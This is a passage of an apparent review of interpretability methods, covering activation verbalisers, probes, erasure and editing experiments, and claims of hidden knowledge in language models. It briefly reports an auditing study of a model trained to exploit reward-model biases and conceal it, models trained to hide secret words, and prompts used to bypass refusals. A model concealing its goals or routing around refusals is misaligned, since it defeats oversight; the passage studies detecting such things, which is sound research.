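Li and colleagues measured how well a language model could answer questions without any activations. They used a test from earlier work on verbalisers, which has six kinds of question, such as the currency of a country, the sport of an athlete or the constellation of a star. In the currency questions, for example, the target processes a text that names the country, and the verbaliser has to answer from the target's activations. For comparison, they gave the same kind of model the input text and the question, with no access to the target. An answer counted as right if it appeared within the first 20 word fragments of the reply.

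| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The table gives the average share of right answers over the six kinds of question. On Llama 3, the trained verbaliser was better than text alone at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). Patchscopes did worse on average although the scoring favoured it. It inserted the activation at each layer of the verbaliser in turn, and an answer counted as right if the reply from any layer was right. When Li and colleagues used only one layer on Llama 3, Patchscopes scored no higher than 0.22 on any of the six kinds of question.

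This result is stronger evidence against the test than against the verbalisers. The verbaliser and the target began as the same model, so the target held no information about currencies that the verbaliser lacked. Even a verbaliser that read the target perfectly could hardly have scored higher than the text-only model. A high score on questions like these is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser reads the target's knowledge, but a tie with the text-only model doesn't prove that it fails to do so.

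A verbaliser can answer from the input text only if it can recover that text from the activations. To test whether it can, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the text from Llama 3's activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3, without the activations, and asked the same six kinds of question. When the reconstruction used the activations of every word fragment, the scores averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbaliser's. When it used a single activation, the better of two reconstructors gave an average of about 0.31, somewhat below Patchscopes with its many attempts.

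The reconstructing model had learned only to copy the input exactly, so it is unlikely to have added the target's other knowledge to the text. Text inversion alone can therefore explain the verbaliser's score on this test, but finding out whether the verbaliser actually works that way requires two models with different knowledge.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

Li and colleagues wrote PersonaQA for this purpose, in three versions. In the first, the invented people have attributes that fit their names, so someone with a Portuguese name is likely to come from a Portuguese-speaking country. The second shuffles the attributes among the people. The third uses made-up names and attributes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target on each version but did not train the verbaliser on facts about these people.

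| Version | Text alone: country | Trained verbaliser: country | Trained verbaliser: other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 72% | 1% to 42% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 3% | 0% to 8% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained verbaliser scored 72% on people who don't exist, twice the text-only score, but only 3% once their names no longer suggested the country. Li and colleagues suggest that it beat the text-only model because it had learned to answer briefly. With the shuffled data, its answers agreed more with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones that the target had learned, so it evidently recovered the name and then guessed from the name's associations.

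The zeros for made-up attributes are harder to interpret. A verbaliser that has never encountered an invented food would have to spell out an unfamiliar word from the activations, which would be difficult even if it read activations well. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

Li and colleagues next fine-tuned the verbaliser as well as the target on the same data about made-up people, this time with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The trained verbaliser averaged 24% accuracy over the six attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 35%. A linear probe on the target's activations did about as well as the trained verbaliser.

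They then replaced the target with a Llama 3 that had not been trained on facts about these people, and kept a verbaliser that had. The target's activations now contained none of the people's attributes, and a blind guess among the ten possible answers is right 10% of the time. Yet average accuracy was 27% for the trained verbaliser and 37% for Patchscopes, no lower than when the target had been trained on those facts. These scores must have come from the verbaliser's own knowledge and some lucky guesses. The similar scores in the previous experiment could have come from the same sources.

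This is consistent with the 14% that Karvonen and colleagues found. Their oracles also had no prior information about the invented people, and the researchers shuffled the attributes, so a score above guessing is evidence of reading. The oracles may have done better than Li and colleagues' verbaliser because they had about 15 times as many training examples as the LatentQA data alone provided. Together, the two studies suggest that present verbalisers can read some facts they don't already contain, but supply their own answers far more readily.

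### Descriptions without a question

If someone asks an oracle whether the target thought a user was Russian, the oracle can get the idea from the question and give a plausible answer without finding anything about Russia in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore argue that an unprompted mention of Russian in a description is stronger evidence. That seems right, though a verbaliser can also make things up without being asked a question.

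Their descriptions often contained false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general subject were right more often than specific ones, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring positions were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. All these comparisons concern claims that anyone can verify by reading the input text. That method doesn't work for privileged claims, which are about what the target represented beyond its input.

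Some descriptions also quoted the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they use to measure whether descriptions are informative. They use those tests to compare verbalisers with one another.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted secret. The model had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases of the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents using the verbaliser found the cause of the model's odd behaviour without access to its training data. The verbaliser hadn't been trained on the documents either, yet some of its descriptions named the Oxford study.

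However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of this target, so the documents had already shaped its weights. It could have named the study from its own weights, whether or not the activation represented the study. For an auditor who wants to know what a model's weights contain, that would still count as unlocking, because the information came from a copy of those weights rather than from the new training. But it wouldn't show that the target was representing the study when it added chocolate to a recipe. One could test for that by starting the verbaliser from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that hadn't been trained on the documents.

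### An oracle that learned to miss a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) gives a reason to distrust verbalisers even when they find nothing, not only when they supply answers that might not be in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles with Karvonen and colleagues' data and procedure, changing only the model that supplied the training activations. Training an oracle on the activations of a model that hides "leaf" might be expected to make it especially good at finding "leaf" in that model.

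The opposite happened. These are the results for models that had trained only on the game and gave helpful clues:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Models hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The loss mainly affected the word the oracle was trained on. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. On models trained to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the gaps between them were smaller, but an oracle trained on the same word still had no reliable advantage.

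A plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in the training activations regardless of the text's topic, but the correct answers to the training questions almost never depended on that word. An oracle could then reduce its errors by ignoring the trace.

The scores are much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported, and some of the difference may come from easier conditions. When a model has just written a clue, an oracle can recover the clue from the activations and guess the word. Bersia and Gaintseva controlled for this by replacing the model's reply with the same neutral sentence, such as "I understand", for every hidden word. The original model's oracle still did well with the models that had learned to give clues, so it must have recovered more from the activations than the text.

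They also looked for the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. When a model gave hints, a linear probe on the leaf oracle's last layers identified which of the five words the model was hiding with 93% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Applying the oracle's own output layer to the same representations ranked "leaf" around 8,800th among all possible word fragments, compared with third in the original model's oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the information was present but the oracle had learned not to turn it into an answer.

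The probe result is weaker than it looks because the probe read an average over the words of the oracle's reply. If the leaf oracle regularly answered "tree" for a model hiding "leaf", the probe could learn that "tree" goes with the label "leaf". Bersia and Gaintseva describe the oracle as receiving the activations at its layer 18, but the probe was already 98% accurate at layer 4, where the information could only have come from words already in the reply. The training and test examples also came from the same ten target models, so the probe may have learned to recognise individual models.

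Bersia and Gaintseva found better support by undoing the changes from oracle training a few layers at a time, without any retraining. Undoing them in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word most consistently. This result locates much of the problem in the oracle's later processing, and it doesn't depend on a new decoder that might have learned the answers.

In any case, the original model's oracle found the word in activations where the specialised one usually missed it, so the specialised oracle's silence was misleading. An invented calculation shows how little such silence is worth. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model hides "leaf", and that an oracle never reports the word when it isn't there. An oracle that finds the word 94% of the time and reports nothing lowers the probability to

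0.5 × 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5) ≈ 6%

With an oracle that finds it 35% of the time, the probability falls only to 39%. In practice we seldom know the detection rate. Testing the leaf oracle on models that hide other words would give too high an estimate of that rate, because it fails specifically on "leaf".

A decoder can also miss information because it reads the wrong layer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, a verbaliser for a layer just before the middle of the model linked the odd behaviour to reward models. Verbalisers for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not that link. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by ten percentage points in either direction.

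### Reading changes in the weights

Some verbalisers describe a change in a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B on single facts or behaviours and recorded how the weights changed. They temporarily added each change to the weights of another copy, the reader, and trained it to describe what the fine-tuned copy had learned. They gave the reader a general prompt with no hint of the subject. They kept only facts that the model could answer questions about after fine-tuning but not before.

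Earlier readers of weight changes readily made up descriptions for changes that contained no information. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their reader to report that it found nothing when there was no change or only a random one. It learned this quickly, but recognising an empty or random change doesn't require understanding a real one.

A more demanding control replaced the weight change with one from another fact or behaviour. This lowered the log-probability of the right description by 0.1255 natural-log units per word fragment. Equivalently, the matching change made each fragment about 13% more probable on average, and a 20-fragment description about 12 times more probable. The decoder was therefore getting some specific information from the weights.

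It could rarely put that information into words. When Chen and colleagues had it generate 100 descriptions of each unseen change, at least one was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Some of the successes with behaviours may be luck, since 100 attempts can cover many common behaviours. Repeating the test with swapped changes would show how many.

### Controls for a verbaliser

The easiest control to run is a text-only baseline, a language model that gets the target's input and the same question as the verbaliser but no activations. It should have the same training in giving short answers as the verbaliser, or it may do worse for reasons unrelated to reading activations. The neutral replies in the Taboo experiment provide a stronger control, because every target processes the same text and a baseline that sees only that text can't tell which word a target is hiding.

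To test whether the verbaliser supplies the answers itself, an experiment should include facts that only the target knows and facts that only the verbaliser knows. Accuracy above the guessing rate is evidence that the verbaliser reads the target's activations in the first case, but counts as a false alarm in the second. For ordinary models, Li and colleagues suggest using facts that only one model is recent enough to have learned, or questions that the two models answer differently from the same text. If adding the target's activations changes the verbaliser's answer to the target's, the verbaliser is probably reading them.

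To test whether the answer depends on the activations at all, an experimenter can keep the question the same and swap in activations from another person, text or model. A verbaliser that names the same favourite food for everyone will fail, but one that recovers the person's name from the activations and answers from its own knowledge will pass, because the name changes with the activations. Swapping between two models that have processed identical text avoids this problem, provided the verbaliser has no prior information about how the models differ.

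Testing a verbaliser on question types left out of its training shows whether it has learned to read activations in general or only to do the tasks it was trained on. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven held-out classification datasets, including news topics and languages, and the oracles did better than untrained copies. But the input text alone is enough to answer questions about its topic or language. Evidence of privileged information also requires questions whose answers neither the text nor the verbaliser's own weights can supply.

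## Whether the network uses what the decoder reads

A decoder may read information that is in the network but has no effect on what the network does. Suppose a probe finds people's birth decades in a language model's representations, and the controls rule out every other explanation. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, for instance to work out whether someone could have voted in 1950. It also doesn't show that the information gives us control, meaning that we could edit the representation and make the model answer as if the person had been born in a different decade.

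Editing a representation and checking whether the model's answer changes usually shows whether the model uses that representation, but the test can be wrong in either direction. A model could store the decade in two places and draw on both, so that editing one copy changes nothing. A strong enough edit could also force an answer by a route the model doesn't normally take.

A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. As Belinkov explains, experimenters train the probe separately, after they have trained the network, so the probe's score doesn't depend on what the network's later layers do with the information.

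### How an intervention tests for use

To test whether a network uses a feature, experimenters change the representation while the network is running and compare the output with the usual one. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) distinguishes removing information from modifying it. If we erase a feature that the network uses, the network should get worse at whatever depends on it. If we change the feature to another value instead, we can make a more exact prediction, that the output will be correct for the new value.

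Changing what the probe reads can change the output even if the network doesn't use that quantity. Suppose a network reads two numbers and outputs the larger, so 34 and 51 give 51. The linear probe from earlier can read their sum, 85, from the representation. If we push the representation until the probe reads 95, we may raise both stored numbers by 5, and the network will answer 56 even though it never added anything. A better test raises the first number by 20 and lowers the second by 20, which leaves the sum at 85. The network now answers 54 instead of 51, so its output can't depend on the sum alone.

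### A property that was useless in training

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case where what the probe found couldn't have helped the network with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help distinguish the three cases. They then trained probes on other sentences to distinguish past from present tense. The probes' training and test sentences shared no relevant verbs, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising them.

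For one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when tense had never varied in training and so had been useless for the task. Its accuracy was 82.9% when the network had trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs, where tense varied. Guessing would have given 50%. The results were similar when the property that never varied was whether the subject was singular or plural, or whether the object was.

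Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for networks trained on the full dataset. Even then, it made almost no difference whether tense had varied in training.

Another experiment used an artificial task in which the network judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half of the strings had a "c" inserted at random, which had no bearing on the answer. Probes still detected the "c" far more often than chance, though less often when the network's representations were small. Apparently, a large network can keep information irrelevant to its task with little loss.

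A network trained on ordinary sentences may still use tense. But the probe scores about the same whether or not tense could have helped the network, so we can't tell from its score whether the network uses it.

### Erasing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's representations to test directly whether the model uses them. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used from every representation, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a linear classifier did little better than always giving the most common label. They then passed the altered representations to BERT's last step, which predicts the word at each position.

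Removing anything from a representation may damage it, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Its accuracy was so high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
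| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But erasing this information did not harm the network's performance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a property can be easy to decode without the network using it at that point, and the two phrase results support this conclusion.

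Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with the effect of erasure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only six properties, a rank correlation has to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Ranking the properties by damage also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. Erasing grammatical relations removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations. The paper warns against using the results to rank the properties by importance.

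Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original erasure method, random removal did more damage than erasure in two of the three cases, so those cases gave no evidence of use. They then tried two methods that remove only one direction per label, which meant 41 directions for grammatical relations instead of 779. Linear probes could still recover almost nothing afterward. BERT's word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with one method and 86.8% with the other, while random removal left it almost unchanged. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the loss is 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with more than 85 with the original method.

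Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries. The original erasure there removed few directions and did no harm, so excessive removal isn't a concern. But it might have removed too little, because the method erases only what a linear classifier can find.

The effect of erasing information also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues made BERT guess a hidden word from its context, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Erasing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to work out a missing word but no longer use them at the last step. When an experiment finds no evidence that a network uses some information, that result applies only to the task and layer tested.

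Other probes have found features that a network does use. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues with a probe that read whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When they used the probe to adjust a language model's representations, the model did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, not the state of the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time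 before training and 0.01% of the time after.

The model could hardly have memorised the games. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games with that opening.

They then trained probes to predict from the model's representations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20% of the squares wrong, compared with 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. At the model's best layer, probes with a hidden layer got only about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with at least 25% on the random network.

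A short computer program can work out the board from the list of moves, so a probe might have learned to do the same. The probe's poor scores on the random network make this less likely. As with other probes, though, the scores don't rule it out, because the trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the representations step by step until the probe decoded a changed board, for example with one disc white instead of black, and repeated this in each of the later layers. If N moves were legal on the changed board, they compared those with the N moves the model ranked highest, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

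Another thousand edits produced boards that no sequence of legal moves could reach. With these edits, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially good evidence, because the edits can't have worked by replacing the record of one legal game with that of another. The probe was also trained only to read boards, and the edits were chosen only to change its reading, not to produce particular moves.

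Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's failure that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. When they trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the current player or to the opponent, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. Always choosing the most likely state for each square at that point in the game would have scored 61.8%.

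We can see why the earlier target was so hard for a linear probe. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t

This is the earlier parity problem with different numbers, so a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones but do little more. The probe with a hidden layer decoded whose disc was on each square and then computed the colour itself.

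The conclusion therefore depended on what the probe was trained to predict. From the black-and-white results, someone who trusted only linear probes would have concluded that Othello-GPT hardly represents the board, while someone who accepted stronger probes would have concluded, as Li and colleagues did, that it represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem the natural description to a person watching the game. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also described the board from the player's side and found that a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer model.

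The new description also made the edits much simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the representations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the older step-by-step method. Making an occupied square look empty left 0.02 errors on average, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

The model may not always rely on the board, even though editing the board can change its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could first be read correctly. They suggest that it uses a simpler rule when few squares are empty, since most of those are then legal moves. Yet editing the board in this part of the game still worked, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model may combine two methods,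 or it may use the board to refine a first guess. Either way, the edits show that the board can control the output, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

### Causal tests that fit any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that even with a follow-up intervention, whether we can trust a nonlinear decoder depends on how much freedom it has. Othello-GPT alone might suggest that the intervention is enough.

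The paper examines tests of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In these tests, researchers choose an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the network's representations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the representation.

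Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. Given 34, 51 and 10, this algorithm gets 85 and then 95. Given 20, 30 and 7, its first sum is 50. If we replace the 85 in the first calculation with this 50, the algorithm outputs 60. We then use the map to make the same swap inside the network's representation, translate back, and check whether the network also outputs 60. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm agree.

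An unrestricted map can make this test succeed on a network that never adds. This requires that different inputs always produce different representations, so that the map can recover the three numbers and do the first addition itself. The network's remaining layers must also be able to produce every possible answer from some representation, so that after the swap the map can select one that makes the network answer 60. Because the map has to be reversible, there must be enough such representations for it to use a different one for each combination of values. Under these conditions, the map computes the answer and the network only converts the vector it receives into an output.

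The experiments show that this happens in practice. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned no algorithm. The 80% figure has to be judged against the score from guessing, but a similar score on a trained network would be poor evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

Most research of this kind avoids the problem by assuming that networks encode information linearly and allowing only linear maps. This assumption may be false, in which case linear maps will miss features that the network uses, but dropping it altogether makes the test vacuous. Whether a feature is linear also depends on how we describe it, as Othello-GPT illustrates. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the square of a distance. This is a nonlinear representation of distance, but we could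 equally call it a linear representation of the squared distance, which is what the law of gravity uses.

The Othello experiments are less exposed to this problem. If researchers fit a map to maximise interchange accuracy, they select it for producing the right outputs after a swap. Li and colleagues fitted their probe only to the board and used the moves as a separate test. Nanda and colleagues had even less freedom, since they used one fixed direction for each state of each square. Researchers who fit a flexible map to the outputs should at least fit the same kind of map to a random network and compare the scores.

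### Whether unused information counts as knowledge

On one view, a network knows something only if it uses that information. The networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained encoded information about tense that had never helped them perform their task. A probe can show that this information is present, but on this view it would be misleading to say that the networks know it.

The opposing view is that information counts as knowledge if a modest effort can make it usable. The password-locked models are a good argument for this view. It would be odd to say that a model didn't know how to program when a single demonstration could restore the skill, and dangerous to say so if the hidden skill were harmful. Deeb and Roger's definition goes further and places no limit on the effort.

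Part of this disagreement disappears once we specify when the model has to use the information. A model doesn't use Marie Curie's year of birth when someone asks it for a recipe, but that doesn't show it lacks the information. A sensible requirement is that the model would use the information in some situation where it mattered. The hard cases are those where no ordinary prompt has gotten the model to use it. Datta and colleagues' letter-counting models may be one, since probes could often read the right count while the models' own answers were little better than guesses.

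To explain why a model gave a particular answer, or to claim that it carries out a particular algorithm, we need evidence that it uses the information the probe decodes. An intervention has to test that answer or algorithm at the relevant layer, because evidence that the model uses the information elsewhere doesn't show that it uses it there. To claim that an edit will change the model's behaviour, we need evidence that editing the representation controls that behaviour, and it may not matter whether the model normally produces the behaviour in the same way.

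Recoverability is the better standard for judging what someone could get out of a model, including one that has been through unlearning. It needs a stated limit on effort, because with unlimited training almost any model could be made to do almost anything. Usable information needs a stated family of decoders for much the same reason. Presence alone is enough if we only want to read the information and pass it to another program. Ravichander and colleagues point out that probes remain useful for this, because it doesn't matter how the information got there or whether the original network needed it.

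An experimenter who waits until after fine-tuning to test whether a network uses some information can't tell from the result whether training unlocked the skill or taught it. A model that has just learned to count letters will use its letter counts, so erasing them will damage its answers just as it would if the model had always been able to count. The experimenter has to intervene on the original network, before any training on the task.

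## Claims of hidden knowledge in ordinary language models

Nobody keeps a record of what an ordinary language model learned in training, so a claim that it has knowledge that its outputs don't show must depend on the design of the experiment. Most of these experiments use linear probes. A linear probe starts with no knowledge, but it could still have memorised the answers or computed them.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

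Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and give each candidate a score. The degree of knowledge is then

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. There are two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write them puts the right answer first in three pairs, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.375. Ranking them by the probability the model gives to "correct" when it judges each answer gets five pairs right. A probe on the model's representations ranks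 all eight correctly.

Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct.

The internal score came from a linear probe that reads the representation of a question together with a candidate answer. It was trained on 2,000 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, all of which the model already answered correctly. For each question, the model's own answer served as the right example and another sampled answer as the wrong one. If the training set had included questions whose answers the model didn't know, nothing in the model's representation would have marked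 those answers as right, and the probe could have reduced its errors on them only by learning something else.

They tested the probe on about 1,700 other questions. For each one they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and for the 64% of questions where the recorded right answer never came up, they added it. The probe beat the best output score in all twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. Luck probably doesn't explain this, since the model gave more than 200 different answers, on average, to each spouse question.

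Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from the training set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that nobody asked about in one set was an answer in the other. A probe therefore can't have memorised the test facts directly, but the same record label or manufacturer can be the right answer in both sets, so a probe could learn which companies are usually right, as Zhong and colleagues' prompts did. However, spouses rarely repeat as answers, and the gap appeared for those questions too.

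A more general worry is that the probe may have learned in part what a database entry looks like. Every right answer in the training set matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes a model's output more erratic. The right answers added to the test also came from the database. A classifier given only the text of each answer would show how well the probe could do from wording alone. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the output scores had no training. Fitting a small classifier to the output scores with the same labels would make the comparison fairer.

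### How much the output already contains

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case where most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether the conclusion followed in each of 1,200 logical arguments, half of which were valid. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on argument structures left out of the probe's training.

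The margin is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The margin, which needed no training, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. The model still answered "yes" every time because the margin was above zero for every argument. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other argument structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version of the model with eight billion weights, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

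This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K compares answers to the same question, so a fixed bias towards "yes" doesn't change it. One of the paper's output scores was also already equivalent to a margin. Two of Villuri and colleagues' other controls raise more serious doubts about probes in general.

A probe trained on representations of the conclusion without its premises had an AUROC of 0.82, and one trained with the premises of a different argument had 0.83. The original probe could therefore have got much of its 0.96 without anything that depended on checking the logic, since many false conclusions were less plausible sentences. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles exchanged, the probe without premises fell to 0.59 while the original probe still reached 0.92, which is much better evidence that the network had checked the argument.

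The other control used answers that the models wrote themselves. When the labels came from crude keyword matching, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as a probe (0.870 for the text features, 0.856 for the probe). With more careful labels for a four-billion-weight model, the text features did better than the probe by 12 to 13 points. When the models failed, they tended to write fragments, which can be spotted without a probe. Fragments are less of an issue for Gekhman and colleagues, whose candidate answers are short names, but the result shows why a text-only baseline is worth running.

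Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, instructed eight models to conceal their knowledge when answering multiple-choice questions. The method takes a set of questions the model could answer without that instruction and averages the difference between the representation of the right option and those of the wrong options to get a single direction. For a new question, it picks the option furthest along that direction. It picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time on questions the models could answer without the instruction, and 28% to 40% of the time on questions they couldn't, compared with 25% for guessing.

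A probe that worked out answers from the wording should have done well on both groups, so comparing them is a useful check on whether the probe computes the answers itself. The check is imperfect because wording that gives the answer away makes a question easier for both the model and the probe. A low score is also hard to interpret. After unlearning with RMU, the method did no better than on unknown questions, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge from RMU-treated models by retraining them. Dingeto therefore claims only that prompts no longer bring out the answers, and accepts that retraining might.

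### Answers that models refuse to give

Developers train chat models to refuse some questions. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) examined whether the refused answers can still be read from the models' representations. They asked questions with numerical answers about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names, using prompts that bypass the refusals, and took the models' answers as labels. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, so the labels record what the model would reply, true or not.

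A linear probe was trained to predict the model's reply from its representations of a neutral sentence that only named the country or occupation. On held-out items, the predictions for the largest of three models typically correlated with its replies at about 0.7, and sometimes above 0.9. The probes did best on countries and worst on political figures and invented names. These results are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer scored highest.

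The neutral sentence contains no question, so the probe can't be reading an answer the model prepared in response to one. But the probe could be computing the answer itself. Many national statistics rise and fall together, so a probe that reads roughly how rich a country is could predict a model's replies to many questions. Probes on static word vectors for the names, like those Barenholtz used for historical figures, would show how much of the correlation this explains.

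Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, which have not had instruction training and don't refuse, and applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions. On many questions, these probes predicted the tuned model's replies about as well as probes trained on that model, though they often transferred poorly for political figures and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the representations of some refused information remain after instruction training.

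That is plausible, but the held-out data in this test were the tuned model's replies rather than new countries or occupations. Suppose a probe memorises that the base model's answer for France is 40. If the tuned model represents France in nearly the same way and also replies 40, the memorised answer will transfer. Testing the transferred probe only on countries missing from its training data would rule this out.

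In their last experiment, they bypassed the refusals again and asked the tuned models which of two items ranks higher on some attribute, for up to 15,000 random pairs. They then ranked the items by giving each one the score that best predicted its wins and losses. The probes' values correlated with these rankings, with a rank correlation above 0.7 for two of the questions about occupations. This is evidence against the idea that the models generate a new number for each prompt. The paper also describes the information as actively used, but establishing that would require intervening on the representation. The comparisons and the probes' values might both depend on the same general impression of an occupation.

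### Searching for truth without labels

A probe that never sees a right answer can't memorise any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built contrast-consistent search on this idea. They write out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record both representations. From each they subtract the average for its group, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is. Training minimises the average of

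[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

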